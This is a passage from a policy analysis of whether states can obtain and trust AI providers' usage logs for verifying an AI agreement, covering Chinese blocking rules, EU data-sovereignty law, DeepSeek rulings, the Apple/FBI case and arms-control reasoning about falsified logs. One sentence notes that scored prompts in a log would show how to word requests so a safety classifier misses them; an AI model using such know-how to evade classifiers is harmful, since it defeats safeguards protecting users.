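The first case began in April 2024, when European Commission officials inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The Commission was investigating whether foreign subsidies had given the company an unfair advantage. According to China Daily (2026), it asked for employees' emails and other data stored on servers in China. Nuctech refused, citing China's data security law, and asked two EU courts to suspend the investigation, but both declined. The courts reasoned that the Commission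 could demand whatever the company's European offices were technically able to open, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs in *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026).

On 15 May 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced that the Commission's cross-border demands were improper and that no organisation or individual could help carry them out. It made a similar announcement on 19 August about an EU investigation of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that was trying to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. The August announcement was aimed at the flow of information out of China. The law firm CMS notes in *State Council Decree 835* (2026) that it did not dispute the EU's right to investigate the purchase. The ministry objected to "extensive and unnecessary" requests but did not specify which, so a supplier or a bank in China can't easily tell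 which questions it may answer.

When CMS wrote about the August case, it knew of no prohibition order and no entry on the malicious entity list. But the decree can already apply to a demand for a usage log. Suppose a US court ordered a Chinese provider's California office to produce prompts stored in Hangzhou. The court would rely on the company's control over the data, as the Commission did, and China could object that the data was on its territory. Mei (2026), in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, describes the Nuctech dispute in these terms and compares it to the Microsoft case over emails in Dublin. Mei adds that Chinese penalties would be largely symbolic for a European company with no assets in China. They would be a far greater threat to a Chinese AI provider, which has staff and data centres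 there.

The EU responds to such refusals by assuming the worst. Geopolitechs recounts an investigation of Chinese paper makers in 2010 and 2011, in which Chinese banks withheld loan records, citing confidentiality. The European Commission replaced the missing figures with much higher borrowing costs, including rates paid by lower-rated companies in Taiwan. It concluded that the paper makers had received large subsidies, and an EU court upheld the decision.

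State B might be tempted to treat a missing log in the same way. A wrong guess in a trade case leads to an unjustified tariff, but in the substation case B would be treating compliance with a confidentiality law as evidence of an attack. An innocent provider could not lawfully produce the records that would clear it unless its government agreed.

### Sovereignty as Chinese officials and scholars describe it

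Chinese officials present Decree 835 as a defence against what they call long-arm jurisdiction. Its third article states that China opposes "hegemonism and power politics" and any foreign interference in its internal affairs. In the Nuctech case, the Justice Ministry's spokesperson accused the EU of "arbitrarily demanding broad and unnecessary information located within China", which the ministry considered a clear violation of international law. Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the EU had asked banks in China for details unrelated to its JD.com investigation, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026).

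Shi Xiaoli, a professor of international economic law in Beijing, told China Daily that the decree consolidates and expands China's tools against discriminatory foreign measures. Another commentator in the paper, identified as Zhao, said that companies facing such measures would now have the country's support. Nuctech had to argue on its own in the EU courts that Chinese law prevented disclosure. Other companies can now cite a formal ban by their government, although Geopolitechs doubts that this will persuade European judges.

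Geopolitechs also summarises a broader Chinese argument about precedent. If China had stayed silent, it would have seemed to accept that foreign officials could access servers on its territory by threatening a company's local branch with fines. On this view, the foreign state should instead use formal judicial assistance between governments. Some Chinese commentators add that the aim is to make the EU clarify the limits of its rules, not to confront it.

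The argument is quite strong for usage logs. A company threatened with exclusion from a foreign market might disclose more than its government would consider safe, and the secrets it disclosed would be other people's. Any country in State A's position would have the same worry, and the US ban on giving prompts to foreign governments provides similar protection.

China's position is less consistent on jurisdiction abroad. In Article 4 of the decree, China claims a right to regulate conduct outside the country that has an "appropriate" connection to it, but the term is not defined. Morgan Lewis sees this as a move from defensive blocking to asserting China's own jurisdiction. The same article also allows states with competing claims to settle them by treaty, through diplomatic channels or in talks between the responsible authorities. It would therefore be hard to call a request for logs improper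 if it were made under a treaty that China had signed.

These arguments all concern who should decide whether a foreign state sees the records. Neither the officials nor the scholars claim that state control makes the records more accurate, so B could accept every argument and still suspect that someone had edited the log before its release.

### The American warning of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the US Trade Representative issued a joint advisory warning companies with business in China about six State Council decrees, including Decree 835. The agencies said the decrees gave Beijing more power to punish companies for obeying US law and to restrict transfers of technology and capital, according to Prokerala's *Rubio says Beijing's new laws could force American firms to choose*.

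Several other decrees could also affect checks on an AI agreement. *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (China Money Network, 2026), which summarizes the advisory, reports that Decree 837 limits transfers of data and technical personnel out of the country. Decree 834 covers supply chains, and the agencies warned that China could use it to punish companies for audits and due diligence. Decree 841 allows exit bans on Chinese citizens who violate export controls, and China has already restricted travel by AI executives and their families. Even if B obtained a Chinese log, it might be unable to question the engineer who could explain it, at least outside China.

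The advisory predicted Beijing's response: "China will claim that these are routine measures; they are not." Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning made roughly that claim, calling such legislation "the legitimate right of sovereign countries and usual practice around the world". She accused the United States of frequently introducing discriminatory rules. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the advisory on 1 December.

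In Brussels the next day, Rubio defended the advisory as a duty to companies that might have to choose between Chinese and US law. He announced no further steps and acknowledged that China also had complaints about the treatment of its companies. A week before the advisory, his department had told diplomats to describe America's own reach into foreign data centres as normal.

Mao was right that blocking laws are common. Geopolitechs cites a French one, which the aircraft maker Aérospatiale invoked when victims of a plane crash in Iowa sued it and asked for design documents kept in France. In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled that American courts could order disclosure anyway. Decree 835 is unusual mainly for its range of penalties and the discretion it gives officials. The advisory's practical point was therefore reasonable, since a company can't plan around a ban if it learns the scope only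 from an announcement.

### State B's request under both legal systems

Suppose the damaged substation is in the United States, so B is the United States and A is China. The engineering consultancy is the customer of a Chinese provider, which stores its log in China. The FBI writes to the provider and asks for customer 4471's prompts from March.

Suppose American authorities send a Chinese AI provider a letter asking for a user's prompts as evidence in a criminal case. *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (CTILS, 2025), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng, describes the procedure for such requests. Chinese law prohibits the provider from handing over evidence for foreign criminal proceedings without approval. The provider must report the letter within 30 days to a review office under the Ministry of Justice, which consults other authorities and decides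 whether to require a formal request for judicial assistance. If the Americans don't submit one, or if China rejects it, the prompts stay in China.

If the provider wants to show the prompts to clear its name, it can apply to the same office, which normally decides within 60 days but can take longer in complex cases. The application must cover state secrets, data security and personal information, and include the opinion of the provider's regulator if it has one. The lawyers warn against disguising such a handover as an ordinary business transfer, for example by sending the data through a foreign affiliate.

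The FBI could instead seek a US warrant and serve it on the provider's American office. US judges don't automatically excuse a company from complying because a foreign law forbids it. In a civil case that the lawyers describe, a US court found permission in China's Personal Information Protection Law, which lets companies process data without consent to fulfil "statutory duties". The court decided that these included duties under American law. Chinese lawyers criticised the ruling, and it would not protect the provider's staff in Hangzhou from Article 36 or from an announcement under Decree 835.

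If the roles are reversed, so that the substation is in China and the provider is American, the US rules on disclosure apply. The right-hand column below shows the results.

| Route | Log in China, B is the United States | Log in the United States, B is China |
|---|---|---|
| B asks the provider directly | The provider needs Chinese approval before it can answer | The provider may not disclose prompts or outputs; it may disclose some other records |
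| The provider wants to clear its name | It must apply for approval | It needs the customer's consent to disclose prompts |
| B orders the provider's local branch to produce the log | Article 36 still requires approval, and China can declare the order improper | The US ban on disclosing prompts still applies |
| One government asks the other for evidence in a criminal case | Chinese authorities decide | A US court must approve the release of prompts |
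| B asks to search a year of logs for any violation | Only with state approval, perhaps as a data export | No route for prompts; the bulk-data rule may block much of the rest |

If neither the company nor the customer cooperates, the only route both systems provide for getting records in a criminal investigation is a request from one government to the other under their 2000 legal assistance agreement. Such a request could conceivably produce one customer's records for one month, if the home state wanted it to. It would not give B the yearly assurance that nobody had broken the AI agreement, because the process is for investigating particular crimes.

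The handover is also indirect. In China, the Justice Ministry or another contact authority passes the request to the competent body, which may be the Supreme People's Court, the Ministry of Public Security or the Ministry of State Security. The last is an intelligence agency, and in the substation case it could be among B's suspects. An American log would go through the US Justice Department, which China would have similar reasons to distrust. Because the home state collects the evidence, it learns which records B is looking for before B has seen any.

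A new agreement could give a foreign inspectorate more direct access to the records. China's rules already allow for treaties, so its leaders could approve this access without first repealing Article 36 or Decree 835. The United States would probably need Congress to amend the ban on disclosing prompts. Even then, inspectors would receive records that the provider's home state had been able to access since the provider created them.

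## The third-country case for keeping logs out of foreign reach

People outside the United States and China often use chatbots from American or Chinese companies, so US or Chinese law determines which agencies can obtain records of their use. Their own governments have little say in either legal system. US intelligence law also protects them least, since Section 702 exists to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Many of these governments have passed or proposed rules to keep both countries from obtaining their users' prompts. Such rules can make a log much harder for a foreign state to seize, but they do far less to show a rival that the log is accurate.

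Europe has gone furthest in writing these rules, partly because it depends so heavily on foreign firms. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stagnated since, while three non-EU companies control over 70 percent. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* cites the abrupt suspension of a leading US AI model, nine days after the Commission published the proposal, as a practical example of this dependence. Losing access to a model is a different problem from losing control of a log, but a government that can order a company to suspend a model can often also order it to hand over logs.

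### Three kinds of rule and one log file

Suppose customer 4471, the engineering consultancy, is based in Lyon, and its provider keeps the records of its March requests in a single file. People use "data localization" for at least three kinds of rule that could apply to this file.

A storage rule requires the file to be kept in a certain territory. Weak versions require only a local copy, which helps the local police but doesn't keep the file from anyone abroad. Strict versions also forbid copies elsewhere. A transfer rule sets conditions for sending the file abroad or giving it to a foreign authority. An immunity rule requires the company to have no foreign parent or controlling owner that another state could use to compel it. China's rules combine storage and transfer conditions.

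The table shows how each kind of rule, applied alone, would affect different attempts to get the March file.

| Foreign order | Strict storage rule | Transfer rule | Immunity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US police seize a server in Virginia | Works, because the file is not there | No help if the file is already there lawfully | No help if the provider rents space there |
| A US court serves a warrant on an American provider | No help, because the company can retrieve the file | Can make compliance illegal in Europe, but the court may insist | Works, because no American company controls the file |
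| A Chinese agency asks a Chinese provider for help | No help | Can make the help illegal, but the help may stay secret | Works, because no Chinese company controls the file |
| A US court orders a software supplier to fetch the file | No help if the supplier can connect remotely | Can make compliance illegal, but the court may insist | Works only if the supplier has no way into the system |
| Washington or Beijing sends France a formal request | France decides | France decides | France decides |

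The warrant served on an American provider matters most in practice, and a storage rule alone doesn't stop it. An immunity rule also has a gap, because even a European-owned company may come under US jurisdiction if it seeks American customers. None of these rules prevents an intelligence service from breaking in.

### Europe's conditions on foreign orders

The best-known European transfer rule is Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A foreign court or agency's order to disclose personal data has legal effect in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad remain available, but a provider can't justify handing over the March file with an American warrant alone. A company that breaks the GDPR's transfer rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent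 of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 48 covers only personal data. The March file contains some, such as a network address that can be traced to a particular engineer. The protective relay's settings, which an attacker would probably want most, are not personal data, but Article 32 of the Data Act covers them. That article, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law. Lawmakers had ordinary cloud computing in mind, but the Act's definition of the services it covers probably includes hosted AI models.

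Article 32 also gives priority to international agreements, but it allows disclosure without one if the foreign legal system meets three conditions. The system must require orders to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for instance by showing a link to particular suspects. It must allow a court to review the provider's objections, and it must give that court the power to consider the interests that European law protects. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum amount of data.

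An ordinary US warrant fits Article 32's conditions fairly well. Surveillance under Section 702 fits less well because no judge approves individual targets, and a demand under China's National Intelligence Law would probably fail because it can't be challenged in court. Article 32 therefore supports part of the US State Department's claim that US courts make a difference, even though the department dislikes such European rules.

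Under both articles, if a US court insists on disclosure, the provider must break either US or European law, and its choice may depend on which penalty it fears more. A secrecy order makes the American penalty more likely than the European one, because European regulators may never learn that the company complied.

### What regulators found at DeepSeek

The clearest test so far of applying data-transfer rules to an AI provider involved DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot sent users' prompts to China, though no foreign government had ordered the transfer. The free chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission halted new downloads in February and published its findings in April.

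The Commission found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent and without disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. It had also sent the text of prompts, along with information about users' devices and networks, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the user interface. The Commission considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary. DeepSeek blocked these transfers from 10 April, and the Commission told it to destroy the prompts it had already sent. Downloads resumed at the end of the month.

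Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded in June 2025 that DeepSeek's transfers of user data to China broke the GDPR. The company had not convincingly shown that German users' data was protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's, and Kamp cited the Chinese authorities' extensive rights to access data held by Chinese companies. In May she had asked DeepSeek to meet the legal conditions for the transfers, stop them or withdraw its apps from German app stores. It did none of these, so she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content.

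The two regulators' findings are strong evidence on whether the company had a lawful basis for sending the data, but neither regulator reported that a Chinese agency had read any prompts. The findings also show how little a regulator can do once the data has left the country. Officials in Seoul can test whether an app still sends prompts to Beijing, but they have to rely largely on the company to know whether the old copies are gone.

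### SecNumCloud and Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

France concluded fairly early that storage and transfer rules were not enough. Its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issues a security certification for cloud services called SecNumCloud, which has required protection from non-European law since 2022. The provider must have its head office and main establishment in the EU, and must store and process its customers' data there. No single non-EU company may hold more than 24 percent of its capital or voting rights, and non-EU companies together may not hold more than 39 percent. If the provider uses a non-EU supplier, that supplier must have no technical means of obtaining the data.

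The certificate allows foreign technology. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software and obtained the certification in December 2025. If S3NS held the March file, a US court could still order Google to fetch it, but Google should have no way of doing so. That protection depends on S3NS checking Google's software updates well enough to catch a hidden way in, which is hard with software of that size.

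Testimony to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing on 10 June 2025 showed the need for an ownership test. Microsoft's representatives told senators that the company now kept European customers' data in the EU. The rapporteur, Dany Wattebled, then asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said that he could not guarantee this, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft contested requests it considered unfounded.

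His answer accurately described American law, even though he had strong commercial reasons to say yes. It was not evidence that the company had handed over French data. Since the CLOUD Act ended the dispute over the Dublin emails, no promise from the company's French office could override a valid warrant served on its headquarters.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission wants to extend a version of the French approach to public bodies across the EU. In its proposal of 3 June 2026, it argues that the "sovereign" services big foreign providers have started to offer do not solve the central problem, because those providers are still subject to foreign law. The Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services.

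| Level | Who checks | Main rule on foreign control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | Allowed, with conditions |
| 2 | An independent auditor | Allowed if the provider shows that a foreign state or company cannot get customer data |
| 3 | An independent auditor | Forbidden, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country's safeguards |
| 4 | An independent auditor | Forbidden, and no foreign company may control how the software develops |

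All four levels require a provider established in the EU and, with some exceptions, data that stays there. At Level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that no law in the controlling country obliges it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This condition separates American from Chinese owners, because China has required such reports since 2021. A Chinese-owned provider would therefore probably fail even the lowest level.

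The data protected by the annexes can include what are effectively usage logs: records of who used a service, when, and for which functions. From level 2 upward, providers may not send data generated by use of the service outside the EU or let a foreign company train AI on it. An American-owned AI provider might struggle to prove at level 2 that the US government can't get this data. A company that only stores files can leave the encryption keys with the customer, but an AI model has to process the prompt in readable form, at least inside protected hardware.

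Most public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Those whose work helps preserve public order, in areas such as defence, policing and energy, would need level 2, 3 or 4, depending on a risk assessment due within a year of the law taking effect. A private electricity company could carry out a similar assessment voluntarily, and the Commission could later make it compulsory. The Lyon consultancy, as a private firm, would not have to change provider.

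None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the proposal. Members of the Parliament had presented a report on it by 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service (EPRS), still listed it as legislation in progress.

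### Cost, protectionism and security

Cost is the most practical objection. A public body that leaves a foreign provider has to move its data, rewrite software and retrain staff, and the proposal gives it at most 12 months after a risk assessment requires the change. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, asked for migration costs to appear in the summary table because of their effect on the total. The proposal lets a buyer opt out if compliance would be disproportionately expensive or no suitable service exists. EU companies have only 15 percent of the market, so buyers could use those exemptions often.

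American industry's main complaint is that the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is discriminatory. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, stated the position of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, on the day the proposal came out. EPRS found that most of those calling it discriminatory are from outside the EU. Rubio expressed the same worry about public contracts in a November cable to US diplomats.

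The Commission replies that the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement permits restrictions that protect public order. This is a reasonable defence of the ownership test, because the reach of a US warrant depends on who controls the company, so a rule about warrants must also depend on control. The argument is weaker for the separate preference for bids that strengthen European supply chains, which is unrelated to warrants. The Commission suggests limiting this preference to 15 points out of 120.

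Some European critics think the proposal does too little. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposal would probably preserve the status quo. They say it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk, although the declared aim was to use public spending to open up the market. If they are right, most European public bodies' logs will stay with companies that Washington can compel to hand them over.

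The security objection is that keeping data at home can make it less safe. Large foreign providers can spread copies over several continents and often spend more on security than a national competitor can. About a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament lifted a ban on storing government data in the public cloud, and ministries moved important records abroad. Microsoft, which helped with the move and has a commercial interest in promoting cloud storage, reported that an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. Ukraine's greatest danger was losing the data, and storing it abroad was a good protection against that. A country more worried about American warrants could sensibly keep its data at home. The Commission's proposal is meant to limit the loss of security by requiring a cybersecurity certificate from level 2 upward, but the EU-wide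 certification scheme has been in preparation for years and is not finished.

### The company still writes the log

Suppose the storage rule works perfectly, so an American provider keeps the March file near Paris and no copy leaves France. If China, as State B, wants to know whether customer 4471 helped attack its substation, it would still be reading an American company's account of what the customer did. The provider's engineers write the logging software and can update it from Seattle. If they switch off logging for one account, the file is incomplete before it reaches the French disk. Storage in France would make later changes harder only if the provider could no longer edit its own records, and ordinary storage rules do not require that.

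An immunity rule can do more because it may change who writes the log. The consultancy could download an open-weight model, perhaps even a Chinese one, and run it on a French-owned cloud service. Depending on the set-up, the French company or the consultancy would keep the records. Neither Washington nor Beijing could simply order them to leave something out. The French government might be able to, and China has no obvious reason to trust an American ally with the evidence. Switching to such a provider replaces one home state with another, which could help if both rivals accepted the new one. Whether a trustee or a "data embassy" could fill that role is a separate question from localization.

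The audits in the Commission's proposal would add some assurance. Auditors could inspect premises, and at levels 2 and 3 the source code of security-relevant parts of foreign software would have to be audited. If the logging software counts as security-relevant, an auditor might find a routine that drops records. The Commission lists data manipulation among the risks of depending on foreign providers, but its criteria do not require a provider to log every request. The suggested proof that data stayed in the EU includes access logs and monitoring records, which the provider would normally produce itself, so an auditor checking who had opened the March file might have to start with the company's own records.

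European rules also apply mainly to European customers, while State B mostly wants to know what people in State A have been doing. A's intelligence service does not need to buy its AI from a certified cloud in Paris. The rules matter to B if the attacker worked through a European account, as somebody at the Lyon consultancy might have done. B could then need another government's cooperation to get the evidence. An agreement between the United States and China on access to logs would not satisfy Article 48, which calls for an agreement between the requesting state and the EU or one of its members. China would therefore need cooperation from Europe as well as the United States to get the personal data in the March file.

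## Why a state would doubt a rival company's logs

Even if A's government let B read every record from March, B would have to consider whether that government had tampered with them first. B would have reason to worry about this even if A were not unusually dishonest, because a cheating government might be able to produce the same clean file as an honest one. B would then learn very little from the file.

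### Four ways a government could misuse a log

The provider's home state could read the log, withhold parts of it, have entries altered or invented, or keep its own AI use out of it. American and Chinese law openly permit some of this. The rest would need secret cooperation from people at the provider.

| Misuse | Effect on B's evidence | Openly lawful? | Secret help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | None directly, but A learns which records could incriminate it | Yes, though US law often requires a judge's approval | Only silence, if there is a secrecy order |
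| Withholding parts | B's copy is incomplete | Yes, if A admits it | Somebody must tell B that the copy is complete |
| Altering or inventing entries | Records are not authentic | No | Staff who can change the log and its copies, or a break-in |
| Keeping A's own uses off | The log is incomplete from the start | Mostly yes | Very little |

Withholding records does limited harm if A is open about it. If A hands over 900 of 1,000 records and describes the other 100 as military secrets, B knows how much it hasn't seen. Withholding does more harm if A hands over 900 and says there are no more. The provider might not know this has happened, because officials could remove the records while passing the file to B.

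Altering the log takes more work. Lowering one safety score takes a single edit, but A might prefer to invent a customer in a third country who seems to have asked about the breaker. A would then have to fake a payment history and a plausible network address for that customer.

Keeping official uses off the log is easier than falsifying it, and mostly legal. State A's intelligence service can run a model on its own classified network, where the provider never sees the prompts, or sign a contract under which the provider stores no text. The provider could then show State B a commercial log with only authentic entries, and its staff could truthfully swear to them.

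Payments might still reveal such work, but a 1977 US law excuses companies from certain accounting duties in national security matters if the head of the responsible agency directs them in writing, under presidential authority. The exemption covers financial books, not usage logs, and does not require anyone to falsify anything. Even so, B could not assume that an American provider's accounts would reveal secret government work.

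### Whether a government could force a company to falsify records

In the best-known American dispute on this point, a federal magistrate judge in California, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple on 16 February 2016 to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. She relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. The order required Apple to write software that would disable the phone's passcode protection, according to the law firm Weintraub's *Apple Argues It Should Not Be Compelled to Write Software* (2016), and the judge issued it before hearing from the company.

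An iPhone runs only software that carries Apple's digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without the company's secret key. Apple would therefore have had to sign the new software as well as write it. The digital-rights group EFF argued that this signature is Apple's statement that the software is genuine and safe to run. Apple (2016) told the court that signing would mean endorsing code it considered dangerous, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the government from demanding this. By Apple's account, the government replied that it was forcing Apple to act, with only an incidental effect on speech.

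No higher court settled the matter, because the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case. EFF noted at the time that a New York judge had already refused a similar request involving an older version of Apple's software.

A state would probably find it harder to compel a false log than to compel the phone software. Princeton CITP's *Apple/FBI*, a blog post by the computer scientist Andrew Appel, quotes the law professor Neil Richards, who doubted that all computer code deserves protection as speech. But Richards thought Apple might win because the order required "compelled false communication in a relationship of trust", although he called the law on this underdeveloped. One reader objected in the comments that Apple's signature would only trick a machine, and that the case would be more interesting if people relied on a forced certification. B's investigators would rely on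 the log in this way.

The All Writs Act also fits an order to forge logs badly. In the Apple case the order supported a search that a court had authorised, whereas a forged log meant for a foreign government would not help an American court do anything. However, EFF accepts that the government can sometimes compel speech if it has no other way to serve a very important interest. In the Apple case the U.S. government (2016) quoted a Supreme Court opinion that "no governmental interest is more compelling than the security of the Nation".

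An AI provider would have a weaker argument about the burden than Apple had. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software, but one engineer might change a log entry in an hour.

B would still have reason to worry even if American courts always refused to order a falsification. The First Amendment protects a company that objects, but it would not stop a provider that is willing to help. An agency might also seek the key with which a provider signs its logs, rather than ask the provider to sign anything false. With that key, it could write entries that looked exactly like the provider's own. In the Apple case, the government suggested in a footnote that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key, and cited an appeals court decision upholding penalties for a company that had failed to surrender an encryption key. Apple said the security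 consequences would be catastrophic.

Chinese law doesn't openly authorise falsification either, but a Chinese provider would find it much harder than an American one to refuse a government request. Apple refused one publicly, and dozens of prominent computer scientists signed a brief supporting the company. A Chinese provider could not count on an independent court and might not be allowed to announce the request.

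The United States would therefore have good reason to think that a Chinese provider is more likely to comply. China could reply that American court records are a poor guide to how often US companies cooperate, because a company that agrees quietly never appears in them.

### How much a clean log should reassure B

Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is cheating, and suppose an honest A always shows a clean log. The more often a cheating A could show a clean log too, the less seeing one should reassure B.

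In 100 such situations, A would be cheating in 20 and honest in 80. If a cheating A could produce a clean log 90 percent of the time, B would see 98 clean logs, 18 of them from a cheating A. A clean log would therefore lower B's estimate of the chance that A is cheating only from 20 percent to about 18 percent (18 ÷ 98). If a cheating A could produce a clean log only 10 percent of the time, B would see 82 clean logs, two of them from a cheating A, and the estimate would fall to about 2 percent.

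B might well start with a higher estimate. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who think Beijing has a long history of deception, including in arms control. The last column shows the result for an American official who shares this view and starts at 50 percent.

| Chance that a cheating A can show a clean log | B's estimate after a clean log, starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
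|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% |

The log is equally clean in every row, so the differences come only from how hard it would have been to fake. This gives an honest A a strong reason to make its logs hard to falsify, because otherwise it cannot use them to show B that it is honest.

A record that incriminates A would be far more persuasive, because A has little reason to forge evidence against itself. B should still be careful if the record blames a customer in a third country, since A might have invented that customer.

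### Why opening the log could be dangerous for A

A could respond to B's doubts by offering more access. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often don't do this because inspectors would also see things that would help the inspecting state win a war. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason that arms control fails, they argue, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

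They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the first state will keep to a deal only if

[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheat's expected loss. The model assumes that successful arming becomes known at once, so the cheat loses the reward whether it succeeds or is caught.

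If arming is quick or very rewarding, monitoring has to be better. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships with a similar impact, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships. An AI model that helps write malicious code is also hard to tell apart from a civilian tool, since engineers use the same model for ordinary work.

The inspected state limits how much it reveals because, past some point, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if catching cheating requires no more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

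Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections. The organisation responsible for hiding the programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons to hide.

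B could make the same mistake with a log. If an honest A would refuse access half the time to protect its secrets, and a cheating A would refuse 80 percent of the time, a refusal should raise B's estimate of the chance that A is cheating from 20 percent to only about 29 percent.

Sometimes a state wants to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. They never reached a similar agreement on armies or air forces. Britain resisted the inspections such a deal required, partly because they would have shown that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". A might likewise refuse to open its logs because they would show that its armed forces hardly use AI.

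A usage log contains many secrets. Account names could show which ministries and defence contractors use the model. Prompts reveal methods, because an analyst who asks the model to compare two satellite images discloses what the images show and what the analyst is looking for. Even without the text of the prompts, a sudden increase in night-time activity on a naval shipyard's account could reveal military interests. The safety flags would also help an attacker, since thousands of scored prompts would show how to word a question so that the classifier misses it.

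The provider is also cautious, because companies fear losing the insights behind their competitive advantage (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*). Separating military records from civilian ones would help, but a contractor may use one account for both. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma for states that want to limit military uses of a technology without giving up valuable civilian ones.

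The trade-off could be even worse for logs than in Coe and Vaynman's model, where more openness brings a better chance of catching a cheat. If A's provider wrote every record and could have changed any of them, showing B ten times as many might hardly improve B's chance of catching A cheating. A could expose its users and methods and still leave B almost as doubtful.

The trade-off may not explain every failure to agree. Coe and Vaynman found it in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open to a deal. If they aren't, better access to logs would do little to bring one about.

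### Reasons to give a rival's log some weight

Large-scale falsification would be hard to keep secret if it involved many of the provider's staff. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections among the ways to check AI developers' claims, because employees can confirm or contradict what their employer says. Coe and Vaynman report that the outside world discovered parts of Iraq's concealed weapons programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. But B can't rely on a similar defection, and secrecy laws and exit bans make defections by engineers less likely. Staff who help an intelligence service run a model on a classified network may also see nothing wrong with that work.

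A provider caught falsifying its logs could lose foreign customers, especially those who rely on its records in audits or lawsuits. This should make companies reluctant to falsify them, but commercial pressure can also push companies to comply with a government's demands. In the iPhone case, the US government alleged that Apple had made special accommodations for China, such as moving Chinese users' data to state-owned servers, and noted that these accommodations gave Apple access to a huge market. Apple denied any special treatment and said it used the same security protocols everywhere. If A's government is one of the provider's biggest customers, or can withdraw its licence, the provider might consider refusing worse than risking exposure.

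Tampering can also make the log inconsistent with the provider's backups and billing database. If the bill covers 1,000 requests and the log contains 999, an inspector can ask about the discrepancy. Someone who deletes records months later could easily miss a copy.

Comparing copies of a log works much less well if the software recorded a harmless prompt in place of the real one from the start, because every later copy would contain the same false entry and even the number of requests would match. A record held by a customer or reseller outside A's control is therefore more useful to B than another backup in A.

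Finally, B doesn't need certainty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a moderate chance of being caught can be enough to make cheating unattractive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from three types of nuclear agreement, recommends building an incomplete system early, with the powers and precedents needed to close its gaps quickly later.

Combining imperfect checks can also reduce B's doubt. If a cheating A would pass each of two checks half the time, passing both would lower B's estimate of the chance that A is cheating from 20 percent to about 6 percent. This works only if the checks can fail independently, so comparing the log with a backup would add little if the same engineer could edit both.

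### The Safe AI Forum's three approaches
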